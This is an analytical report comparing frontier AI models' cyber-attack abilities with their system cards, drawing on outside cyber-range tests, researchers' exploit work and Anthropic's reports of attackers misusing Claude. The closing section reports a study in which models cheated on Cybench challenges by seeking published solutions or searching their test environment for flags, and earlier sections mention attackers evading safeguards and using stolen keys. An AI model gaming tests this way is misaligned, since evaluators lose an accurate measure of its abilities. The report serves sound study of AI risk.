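With p at 2% and d at 10%, this is about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. Without detection, the chance would be about 45% after 30 attempts and would keep rising with more.

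Detecting an attack protects the network where it is detected, but not necessarily other networks. If an attacker makes one attempt at each of 30 similar companies, about as many targets as GTG-1002 had, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has about a 45% chance of getting into at least one. Companies could lower that chance by warning each other in time.

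## Later tests of released models by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can test a model again after its release, often with harder tests than the developer had. When they find stronger cyber capabilities than the system card reported, they may have elicited those capabilities better or tested a different version of the model. The developer's tests may also have been too easy to show the model's full capabilities.

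### Different versions under one name

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers may have to start on an earlier checkpoint. If further training improves the model, the system card describes a weaker version than the one customers use.

In its system card for o1, a model released in December 2024, OpenAI reported testing a near-final checkpoint for dangerous abilities, including hacking. It said later training had mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formats, and it judged that the results still applied to the released model. This may be right, but readers can't check it without scores for both versions. Turtayev and colleagues also found in their CTF experiments that small improvements in formatting can affect hacking performance.

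The evidence is better for Claude Mythos Preview, because outside evaluators tested two versions of it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes this "April" version from an "early" one, an internal checkpoint that some evaluators had used.

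AISI tested both versions of Claude Mythos. The earlier version completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. It never finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

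Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. If the two versions were equally good and completed 9 of the 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a difference of at least three completions about 37% of the time. However, the Cooling Tower results and other benchmarks also suggest an improvement.

Other evaluators tested only one version or didn't make clear which version they tested. The published score on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, which tests whether a model can write rules for detecting attackers, comes from the early version. The score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, comes from the April version. The result from XBOW is harder to match to a version because Epoch AI couldn't confirm the details of XBOW's benchmark.

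The early version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Some commentators had cited the similar scores as a sign that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI thinks they were right about the early version, but that Glasswing participants had a much better one. The outside tests had therefore gone out of date, as a system card can. AISI published its first results after the announcement and under the name Mythos Preview, so readers could easily have assumed they described the model Anthropic was distributing.

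### How far ahead of the trend the models were

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index and plotted models' scores by date. Scores since early 2025 had risen roughly in a straight line. The April version of Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than it would have on that trend, and GPT-5.5 about three months earlier. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

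Since the early version was close to GPT-5.5, the difference between the model's two checkpoints equaled very roughly four months of progress across the industry. Comparing the early checkpoint with competing models could have understated the model's lead by more than half.

The index depends partly on figures from the developers, so it isn't a fully independent check. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources, one of which is Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench, a test of attacks on programs that control cryptocurrency. Epoch AI took the 100% score on that test from Anthropic's statement that the model had exploited every flaw tested. The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts, from one to 16. But Epoch AI left out the three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published an average, and including them would probably have increased the lead.

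Nearly all the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit flaws, not how well it can find them. Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code, so it looked at public records instead. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so people may have searched much more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

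When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. The outside evidence clearly supports the claim about exploitation. Epoch AI considers the model very capable at finding flaws but can't say how much better it is than its predecessors at the same cost. Epoch AI sees clearer advantages in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

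### Tests that strong models always pass

Another reason people underestimated the April version, according to Epoch AI, is that many of the benchmarks they first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated. The models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

Anthropic reported in Mythos Preview's card that the model solved 100% of its Cybench challenges, but by then the benchmark was of little use for measuring further progress. In February, Anthropic had already written in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated the company's hacking tests and that it could no longer use them to track progress.

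A simple formula from the theory of testing shows how much a saturated test can hide. Suppose that the chance of solving a challenge depends on the model's ability, θ, and the challenge's difficulty, b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model with ability 4 solves a challenge of difficulty 0 about 98.2% of the time, and a model with ability 6 solves it 99.8% of the time. On a set of 40 such challenges, the better model would solve less than one more on average. On 40 challenges of difficulty 4, the same two models would succeed 50% and 88% of the time, so the better model would solve about 15 more, and the difference in ability would be much easier to see.

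The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym have descriptions too vague to identify them. ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, requires a model to run its own code on the target, but its creators think only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow that. If so, a model that succeeded at every possible task would score only about 65%.

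On Irregular's newest benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was smaller on the company's older, narrowly defined tasks, where average success rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. A system card that reported only the older tasks would have suggested a modest improvement.

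New tests can saturate quickly too. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the benchmarks that could still separate the best models. By early September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score on the original set was a poor guide to its performance on recent flaws, perhaps because the newer flaws are harder or because the model saw published solutions to the older ones during training.

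The 39% may also leave out some of what Astra did in that test. SecurityWeek reports that the model found two zero-days by itself during an evaluation on recently disclosed flaws. A benchmark that counts only exploits for known flaws would not include those discoveries.

### Real systems with no planted flaws

Irregular began building a replacement in the first half of 2026. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark in which every model attacks the same real systems under the same conditions. The targets include phones, databases and browsers, usually with their normal defences. Irregular sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and fixes the starting position, tools and budget. It doesn't plant a flaw or tell the model where to look. The model proves it has reached the goal by retrieving a hidden string. In some challenges, the flaw is publicly known, but the model has to work out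 how to exploit it. Irregular marks these separately because they measure a different skill.

Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty because nobody knows in advance how a model might get in. It considers factors such as the system's complexity, the strength of its defences and how closely other researchers have already examined it. The table gives the success rate in each band of predicted difficulty.

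| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the predictions are only a rough guide below the Elite level. Irregular warns against relying on the prediction for any single challenge and recommends looking at the whole set. The overall improvement is much more convincing than any pattern across the difficulty bands.

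Some of Astra's successes would have practical consequences. In a widely used database, it found a previously unknown flaw that let it run its own code with the server's privileges, and the attack worked on the latest release. It also took control of a browser process, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

Irregular also tests models on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long, multi-stage attacks. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable, so Astra also had a substantial lead over both Mythos models.

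OpenAI included Irregular's FrontierCyber results in Astra's card, so they can't reveal a gap between the card and later tests. A rerun by someone else wouldn't easily reveal one either, because a challenge becomes easier once someone publishes the flaw. Irregular therefore considers results comparable only if the models attempt the same snapshot of the benchmark at the same time. If a model scored higher in December than in September, the cause might be that flaws had been published in between, rather than anything the September testers missed. An evaluator would have to rerun an older model alongside it to tell the difference.

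### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April, when it published its first results for Mythos Preview, that cyber ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the best models, and it then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how three OpenAI models did on the hardest of them.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as having three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration, and research and development. The network's protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs on individual machines.

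AISI worked on the range for five months with the security company SpecterOps and deliberately left no route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either. The testers therefore didn't know whether a solution existed.

Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. Its task was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password. The models had no hints and no internet access.

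| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | n/a |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | n/a |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the model's fastest time as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50.

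The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can reliably solve this range. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. The corresponding figure for GPT-6 Astra is 76%.

According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model work like this on its earlier ranges. The successes also show that Sol failed to find a route that existed. If every model had failed, the reason might have been that the network was secure.

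### What made the network easier to attack

The route may have existed partly because of a mistake by AISI. An error in the router's settings let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that AISI says the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials.

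All the successful runs had this advantage, so even 23 successes can't show whether the models could have got in from outside. The comparison between models is less affected because the error was in the network itself, so Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed. AISI plans to correct the error and test models starting both outside and inside the network.

AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Attackers commonly steal these details to move between machines, so this may have made the attack easier. The systems lacked security updates released from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Real companies often have old machines and forgotten accounts, which would give an attacker more openings than this network did.

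The test differed most from a well-run company in having no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion, though automatic protection ran on the machines. A median run of 15 or 43 hours would give a real team a long time to notice something, and the test can't show whether the models could have avoided detection. Irregular's tests give some reason to doubt that they could. In its tasks on evading security measures, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so the large improvement in breaking into systems didn't extend to avoiding detection.

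AISI also tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, whereas an attacker using the public version would first have to get past them. OpenAI says that, with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around the hacking rules, compared with 59% for Sol.

Other conditions probably held the models back. AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person directing the agent could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

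Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warning that the results aren't proof that AI can reliably break into "any hardened organization today". But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. The results better support this second claim, which doesn't require success against a well-defended target.

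### Zero Energy and OpenAI's own ratings

AISI published its results about three months after GPT-6 Astra became available, and they agree with OpenAI's rating of the model, which was Critical for hacking by the time of its release. Zero Energy comes close to directly testing one part of the definition of Critical, a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI considers the models' behaviour supporting evidence for the Critical rating of both versions.

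The Zero Energy network had a faulty router and no security team, so it arguably wasn't well protected. If so, it offers weaker support for the rating, but that wouldn't mean OpenAI had understated the model's ability. The results also don't contradict OpenAI's lower rating of High for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that level requires less and Sol's failure on one harder network doesn't rule it out.

AISI, an outside institute with years of experience testing these models, underestimated how quickly they would improve, while the developer's rating held up. AISI had expected that no publicly released model would solve the range in 2026, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that they had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The forecast may predate Astra's card, since the range took five months to build.

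As with Mythos Preview, it is uncertain whether the result for GPT-6.2 Astra applies to the released version. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. The shorter gap makes a large change less likely than with Mythos Preview, but only a test of the released version could rule one out.

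## What attackers and security researchers did with released models

After a model is released, attackers and security researchers use it against targets that evaluators did not choose. Their results can reveal abilities that the system card's tests never measured. But a case can be compared with the card only if someone has identified the model and described what the people using it contributed. Security researchers usually do both. Most cases involving attackers are disclosed by the AI company that caught them, and the company often leaves out the model's version.

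### A Linux flaw found with o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and rated its hacking ability below High. About five weeks later, the security researcher Sean Heelan announced that he had used it to find a zero-day in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) stresses that his method was simple, with "no scaffolding, no agentic frameworks, no tool use".

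The flaw appears only when several connections use the server at the same time. Willison's blog post *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, which borrows Heelan's title, quotes Heelan's explanation that o3 had to work out how those connections share data. Heelan knew of no earlier public account of a language model finding that kind of flaw.

Heelan used no scaffold, and five weeks left outsiders little time to learn new ways of using the model, so o3 almost certainly had the ability to find this bug when OpenAI wrote the card. But reading real code for a mistake that nobody has noticed is a different task from the capture-the-flag challenges in the card.

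The discovery doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating, though. Heelan was already examining that part of the kernel, so he had chosen a promising place to look, and he knew enough to recognise a correct answer. The High level requires a model to automate finding and exploiting flaws, which is far more than finding one flaw for an expert.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic prepared readers for Claude Opus 4.6's later performance by writing in its system card that the model had saturated the company's hacking tests. A month later, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, as part of a project with Mozilla, the browser's maker. The older Sonnet 4.5 had already shown some of this ability. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 discovered new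 flaws in 5% of CyberGym's targets with one attempt and in over 33% with 30.

Ben Asher and colleagues also asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox flaws, and they describe in detail how it wrote a working exploit for one of them. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had produced working Firefox exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, so this success was less routine than a reader of the detailed account could easily think. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. If "several hundred" means at least 200, Opus 4.6 succeeded at most 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a tester who made 30 attempts would have about a 74% chance of seeing no successes.

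A person can raise a low success rate by helping the model when it gets stuck. Hacktron, a company that sells AI-based security testing, used Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for the copy of the Chrome browser inside Discord, a chat application. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* reports that this took a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283, and that a researcher spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. At an assumed $100 an hour, his time would have cost about $2,000, nearly as much as the model.

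The target was easier than an up-to-date browser. Discord's copy of Chrome was nine major versions old, and the researcher used a flaw that was already public. Hacktron also notes that the application's main window had no sandbox for the exploit to escape. However, Hacktron used 2.3 billion tokens, 23 times the largest budget AISI allowed for an attempt on its cyber ranges. The comparison is rough because Hacktron's total covers a week of work with human help, but it shows how far an interested user may exceed a tester's limit.

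Three months later, Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* described a similar test of Grok 4.5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's Ultra configuration wrote a working exploit for a recent version of Chrome "with limited nudges". Neither its Medium configuration nor Grok 4.5 completed one. Hacktron reports a token count of about 2.1 billion, close to the earlier figure, so the main change was that the model needed less help. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Pedhapati doesn't say how many hours he spent on the nudges, and the two tests used different versions of Chrome.

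*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a more systematic test, run in January 2026. Heelan gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, and asked for exploits in six scenarios with various modern protections switched on. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Heelan published his code and reported the failures, so others can check how reliable the models were. The test covers only exploitation because he supplied the flaw.

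Success against a laboratory copy may not carry over to the real system. In another Hacktron project, a researcher had Opus 4.6 write an exploit for the browser software that PostHog, an analytics company, runs on its servers. Hacktron reports that the exploit worked fully in the laboratory but stalled on the live system, which differed in one detail. The researcher then switched to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on or around that day. Hacktron eventually got its code running on PostHog's servers. Anthropic had warned of this problem when it released Sonnet 4.5, writing that real problems are more complex than its evaluations and that implementation details matter a great deal.

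### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same exploit

In July 2026, Hacktron's researchers were trying to break into OpenAI's community forum through a flaw in a library that decodes images. They began with Claude Opus 4.8. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* quotes them saying the model "struggled across several sessions to produce a working exploit". After Anthropic released Opus 5, the researchers ran it in a loop against their own copy of the forum software, and it produced a working exploit within a few hours.

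Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 25 July the researchers used the exploit on the real forum and combined it with a flaw in OpenAI's login system to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. One account gave them access to OpenAI's internal code. They proved they had access by proposing a harmless change, then reported their findings and stopped. Less than 72 hours had passed since the initial discovery. OpenAI says its bug bounty programme explicitly excluded the forum and that its $6,500 reward was only for the finding in its own systems, although TechRadar presents the work as part of the programme.

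This is good evidence that Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at writing this exploit, but the conditions may also have changed. The researchers had probably learned something from the failed sessions, and Opus 4.8 may not have had the same loop. The researchers also used a special version of Claude for qualified security professionals, so an ordinary customer might have been refused more often.

In *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) objects that the headlines gave the model too much credit. People chose the target, noticed how the forum handled images and found the weakness in OpenAI's login system. The image library's developers had already fixed the flaw, but the forum still ran an older version. Hacktron also credits its own team with discovering both weaknesses. Opus 5's main contribution was therefore the exploit. Opus 4.8 had failed at this step, which would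 otherwise have needed a specialist.

Estimates of how much work humans did depend on which work is counted. Hacktron says the attack on the forum and OpenAI took an agent a few days and humans a few hours. But the attack was part of a wider investigation of the same image library at companies such as Slack and Meta, which took three researchers two months and cost less than $3,000 in tokens. The estimate of a few hours excludes much of what the researchers learned during that investigation.

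The wider investigation also gives some evidence about detection, which most cyber ranges leave out. The researchers sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors. As far as they know, only Shopify noticed, though other companies may have noticed without telling them. If detection is this rare, attackers gain much more from repeated attempts. In the earlier example of an attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt, cutting the chance of detection after each failure from 10% to 0.1% raises the chance of eventual success from 17% to 95%.

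### The researchers' cases compared with the cards

The table shows the time from each model's release to its reported use. The last column is about the kind of ability, because no system card tested the same target as the reported use.

| Model | Released | Card's account of hacking ability | Later use | Delay | Human share | Ability tested in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel | 5 weeks | Heelan chose the code and recognised the flaw | Not directly |
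| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Below High | Wrote exploits in all six QuickJS scenarios | 5 weeks | Heelan supplied the flaw and built the agents | Partly, through prepared challenges |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Saturated Anthropic's tests | Found 22 flaws in Firefox | 1 month | Not given | Yes, but the tests no longer showed a limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Saturated Anthropic's tests | Wrote an exploit for an old version of Chrome | Not given | About 20 hours | Yes, but the tests no longer showed a limit |
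| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | High | Wrote an exploit for a recent version of Chrome | Not given | "Limited nudges" | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Included AISI's results on cyber ranges | Wrote the exploit used on OpenAI's forum | About 1 day | A few hours, plus earlier research | Partly, through the ranges |

None of these cases clearly contradicts a card. The o3 and GPT-5.2 cases come closest, because a reader could have taken "below High" to mean the models were of little use for serious security research. The later models' cards already described strong hacking ability, and outside use added detail about cost, speed and the help the models needed.

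In all the known cases, researchers got these results within weeks or even a day of a model's release. This suggests that the abilities were there from the beginning, since we would expect more cases months after release if cards mainly went out of date because outsiders gradually built better tools. The sample is biased towards this conclusion, however, because researchers like to try new models immediately and get more attention for doing so. They may also never describe a discovery made with a year-old model as a test of that model.

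### What attackers did with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but Anthropic doesn't say which versions. It released several Opus models in that period, and they differed considerably in hacking ability. These cases therefore have no known release date, system card or delay to put in the table above.

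Anthropic does describe how people and models divided the work:

| Group | Work done with Claude | Work done by people | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, linked to Russian state espionage | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Chose the targets and refined the workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted; email taken from at least 8 |
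| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Searched for exposed login details, explored victims' systems, copied data | Set broad goals and made extortion demands | One affiliate took data from about 200 customers of a single software company |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | Searched for flaws in security products, scouted government networks | Developed tools, read the results, joined some intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
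| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | Tested and attacked web applications, partly without supervision | Set the targets | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist | Wrote and debugged exploits, reviewed code, managed sub-agents | Directed the campaign | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Most of this work was ordinary hacking. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. But one person could do more than before. Anthropic describes breaches that took two or three hours and single operators who handled dozens of victims in parallel. As with the espionage campaign of 2025, readers can learn little about this speed and scale from a system card that grades challenges by difficulty.

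The discovery of zero-days is a partial exception. GTG-10007, whose members included two undergraduates, had Claude search for flaws in security products even while the operators were away. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several previously unknown flaws. The methods of finding them were familiar, so the case is consistent with Anthropic's statement about techniques. It is also consistent with what Anthropic had published about Sonnet 4.5's ability to discover new flaws. The larger figure of more than a dozen in a month refers to "possible" finds, some of which may have been false.

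GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, changed it if they did, and repeated this until nothing detected it. AISI expects extra budget to help most on easily checked tasks like this one. The result of a single attempt at evading detection would be weak evidence of how well an attacker could do by repeatedly rebuilding the same program. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", change their malware faster than defenders can learn to recognise it.

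The attackers GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI instead of building a scaffold from scratch. Anyone can download these frameworks, so a test with a plain command line is a poor guide even to what unskilled users can achieve.

Models may also have shortened the time attackers need to turn a published software fix into an attack, a delay that used to protect companies. Attackers can study a fix to learn what the flaw was and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it, but this used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic cites an analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. After testing models on recent Firefox flaws, Anthropic concluded that this bottleneck "has largely fallen away". Attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so developing an exploit faster doesn't speed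 up the whole attack by the same amount.

More autonomous attacks didn't always do more harm. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. As in the GTG-1002 case, a model that can't carry out an attack alone may still be dangerous when skilled people use it.

### Earlier criminal use and the Sonnet 4.5 card

Some evidence of ordinary criminal use was public before Anthropic wrote the Sonnet 4.5 card. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation run with Claude Code. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to make ransomware (software that locks victims' files until they pay) and then sold it. In October, Anthropic wrote that the extortion scheme would previously have needed an entire team.

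These cases don't contradict the Sonnet 4.5 card's conclusion, which was about catastrophic attacks. But they were real examples of two dangers the card listed: serious attacks by unskilled people and a large increase in smaller attacks. The cyber chapter could have discussed the cases alongside the scores. Anthropic's summaries don't name the model used in either case, so we can't tell from them whether an earlier card understated a particular model's capabilities.

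Hackread reported in April 2026 that a lone hacker had used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to take hundreds of millions of citizen records from nine Mexican government agencies. This case is even harder to match to a system card, because Claude Code can run different models and the hacker combined it with another company's model. Neither developer's card could have described what the two would do together.

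### Attacks in which nobody has identified a model

On 27 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, said some of its online services were disrupted, and it later confirmed a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" pointed to AI tools (Daily Sabah, *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*).

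According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the government hasn't publicly identified the tools or methods used in the attack, and its assessment isn't a completed forensic finding. Engadget still called it "an AI-powered hack". As with GTG-1002, speed alone is weak evidence. Burnham may have seen better evidence than he could discuss, but unless investigators name a model, nobody can compare the attack with a system card.

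IBTimes UK reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, some of which took services offline or gave attackers a foothold. The weaknesses they exploited weren't new, and the tools gave their users no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This wider evidence closely matches Anthropic's account, and it comes from an agency that deals with victims and doesn't sell models.

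A confirmed AI attack may involve a model that has no system card. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes a break-in during OpenAI's own tests mainly to an internal research model.

### Why published cases can't give a success rate

People publish their successes far more often than their failures. Suppose only successful attempts become public, and ten appear. They could have come from 20 attempts with a 50% chance of success each, or from 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance. The published record would look the same, but the model in the first case would be far more useful to an attacker who can try only once.

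Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and it says they aren't typical misuse. They therefore show what some attackers achieved with Claude but not how often attackers fail or give up. The report does include at least one important failure, in which GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

GTG-50029's figure of 14 out of 42 targets counts organisations rather than attempts, so it doesn't show how often an attack succeeded. The activist may have tried some targets hundreds of times, or chosen them because they looked vulnerable. The figure is still more informative than a list of victims, because it shows that most of the targets were not breached, as far as Anthropic could tell.

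Researchers sometimes publish failures too, usually to compare models. Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and a new target. Two leading commercial models adapted the exploit to the new target, while three freely downloadable ones didn't. Such comparisons help rank models, but a single target can favour one model by chance.

### What AI companies can't see

GTG-50029 had several AI models review its findings, so Anthropic's records probably cover only part of the work. People who run downloaded models leave no record with the developer. A count of incidents by model would partly measure which companies look for misuse and publish what they find.

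Stolen access keys make detection harder. Attackers took keys from Anthropic's customers and used them to run Claude at the customers' expense. GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing its traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic eventually caught these operations, but others may have escaped notice.

This also limits what one can conclude from Anthropic's finding that nobody used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the cyber cases. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards, but restricted access to Mythos may also have helped, or attackers may have used the models without being noticed. The finding is therefore only mild evidence that the safeguards worked.

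The dates of threat reports can also mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to 10 September, so the public may have learned of one operation about nine months after it was disrupted in December. Measuring from a model's release to the report would greatly overestimate how long attackers took to find a use for the model.

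### Human skill in the results

Hours of work are a poor measure of what people contributed, because it may take years of experience to see within a minute that a model is on the wrong track. Pedhapati's "limited nudges" could therefore have been decisive. Testing this would require repeating the task with a less skilled person or with no human help, and none of the Hacktron cases includes such a comparison.

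The attackers' skill is even less certain. Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and its report describes operators who often didn't understand the systems they had entered. But one of the students in GTG-10007 had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job. GTG-50029 built custom software for finding exposed keys, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much of it the activist could have written without Claude. These cases show that small groups achieved a great deal with AI, but they are weaker evidence that beginners could do the same.

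### How far outsiders can check the claims

Discourse, which makes the forum software, published a security notice and released a fix after Hacktron's report, and OpenAI fixed its login system, so there is little doubt that the break-in was real. But readers have only Hacktron's word for how long Opus 4.8 struggled and how much help Opus 5 had. Hacktron sells AI security testing, so it benefits when people think the technology is powerful.

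Anthropic answered one criticism of its 2025 espionage report by including indicators of compromise for several of the new cases. Microsoft had also reported in July 2026 how GTG-20006 stole data and delivered malware through hotel internet access. This evidence makes it much easier to believe that the attacks happened as described. But traces on a victim's network can't show whether a person or a model chose each command, so claims about how the work was divided still rest on Anthropic's own records.

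## Errors inside the tests that raise or lower scores

A model can pass a hacking test without hacking anything, for example by finding the solution online. It can also fail a test it has the skill to pass, because it refuses the task or the task is broken. The score alone shows neither error, so evaluators usually find them by reading transcripts, the records of everything a model did during a test.

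### How much cheating raises scores

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the AI security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from the public Cybench benchmark. Each model tried each challenge three times, once with no rule against cheating, once with a simple rule, and once with a strict rule that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers audited the 1,518 runs. A run counted as cheating if the model looked for a published solution or searched its own test environment for the flag.

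Without a rule, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes involved cheating:

- Pass rate: 210 / 506 = 41.5%
- Share of passes that involved cheating: 78 / 210 = 37.1%
- Pass rate without cheating: (210 − 78) / 506 = 26.1%

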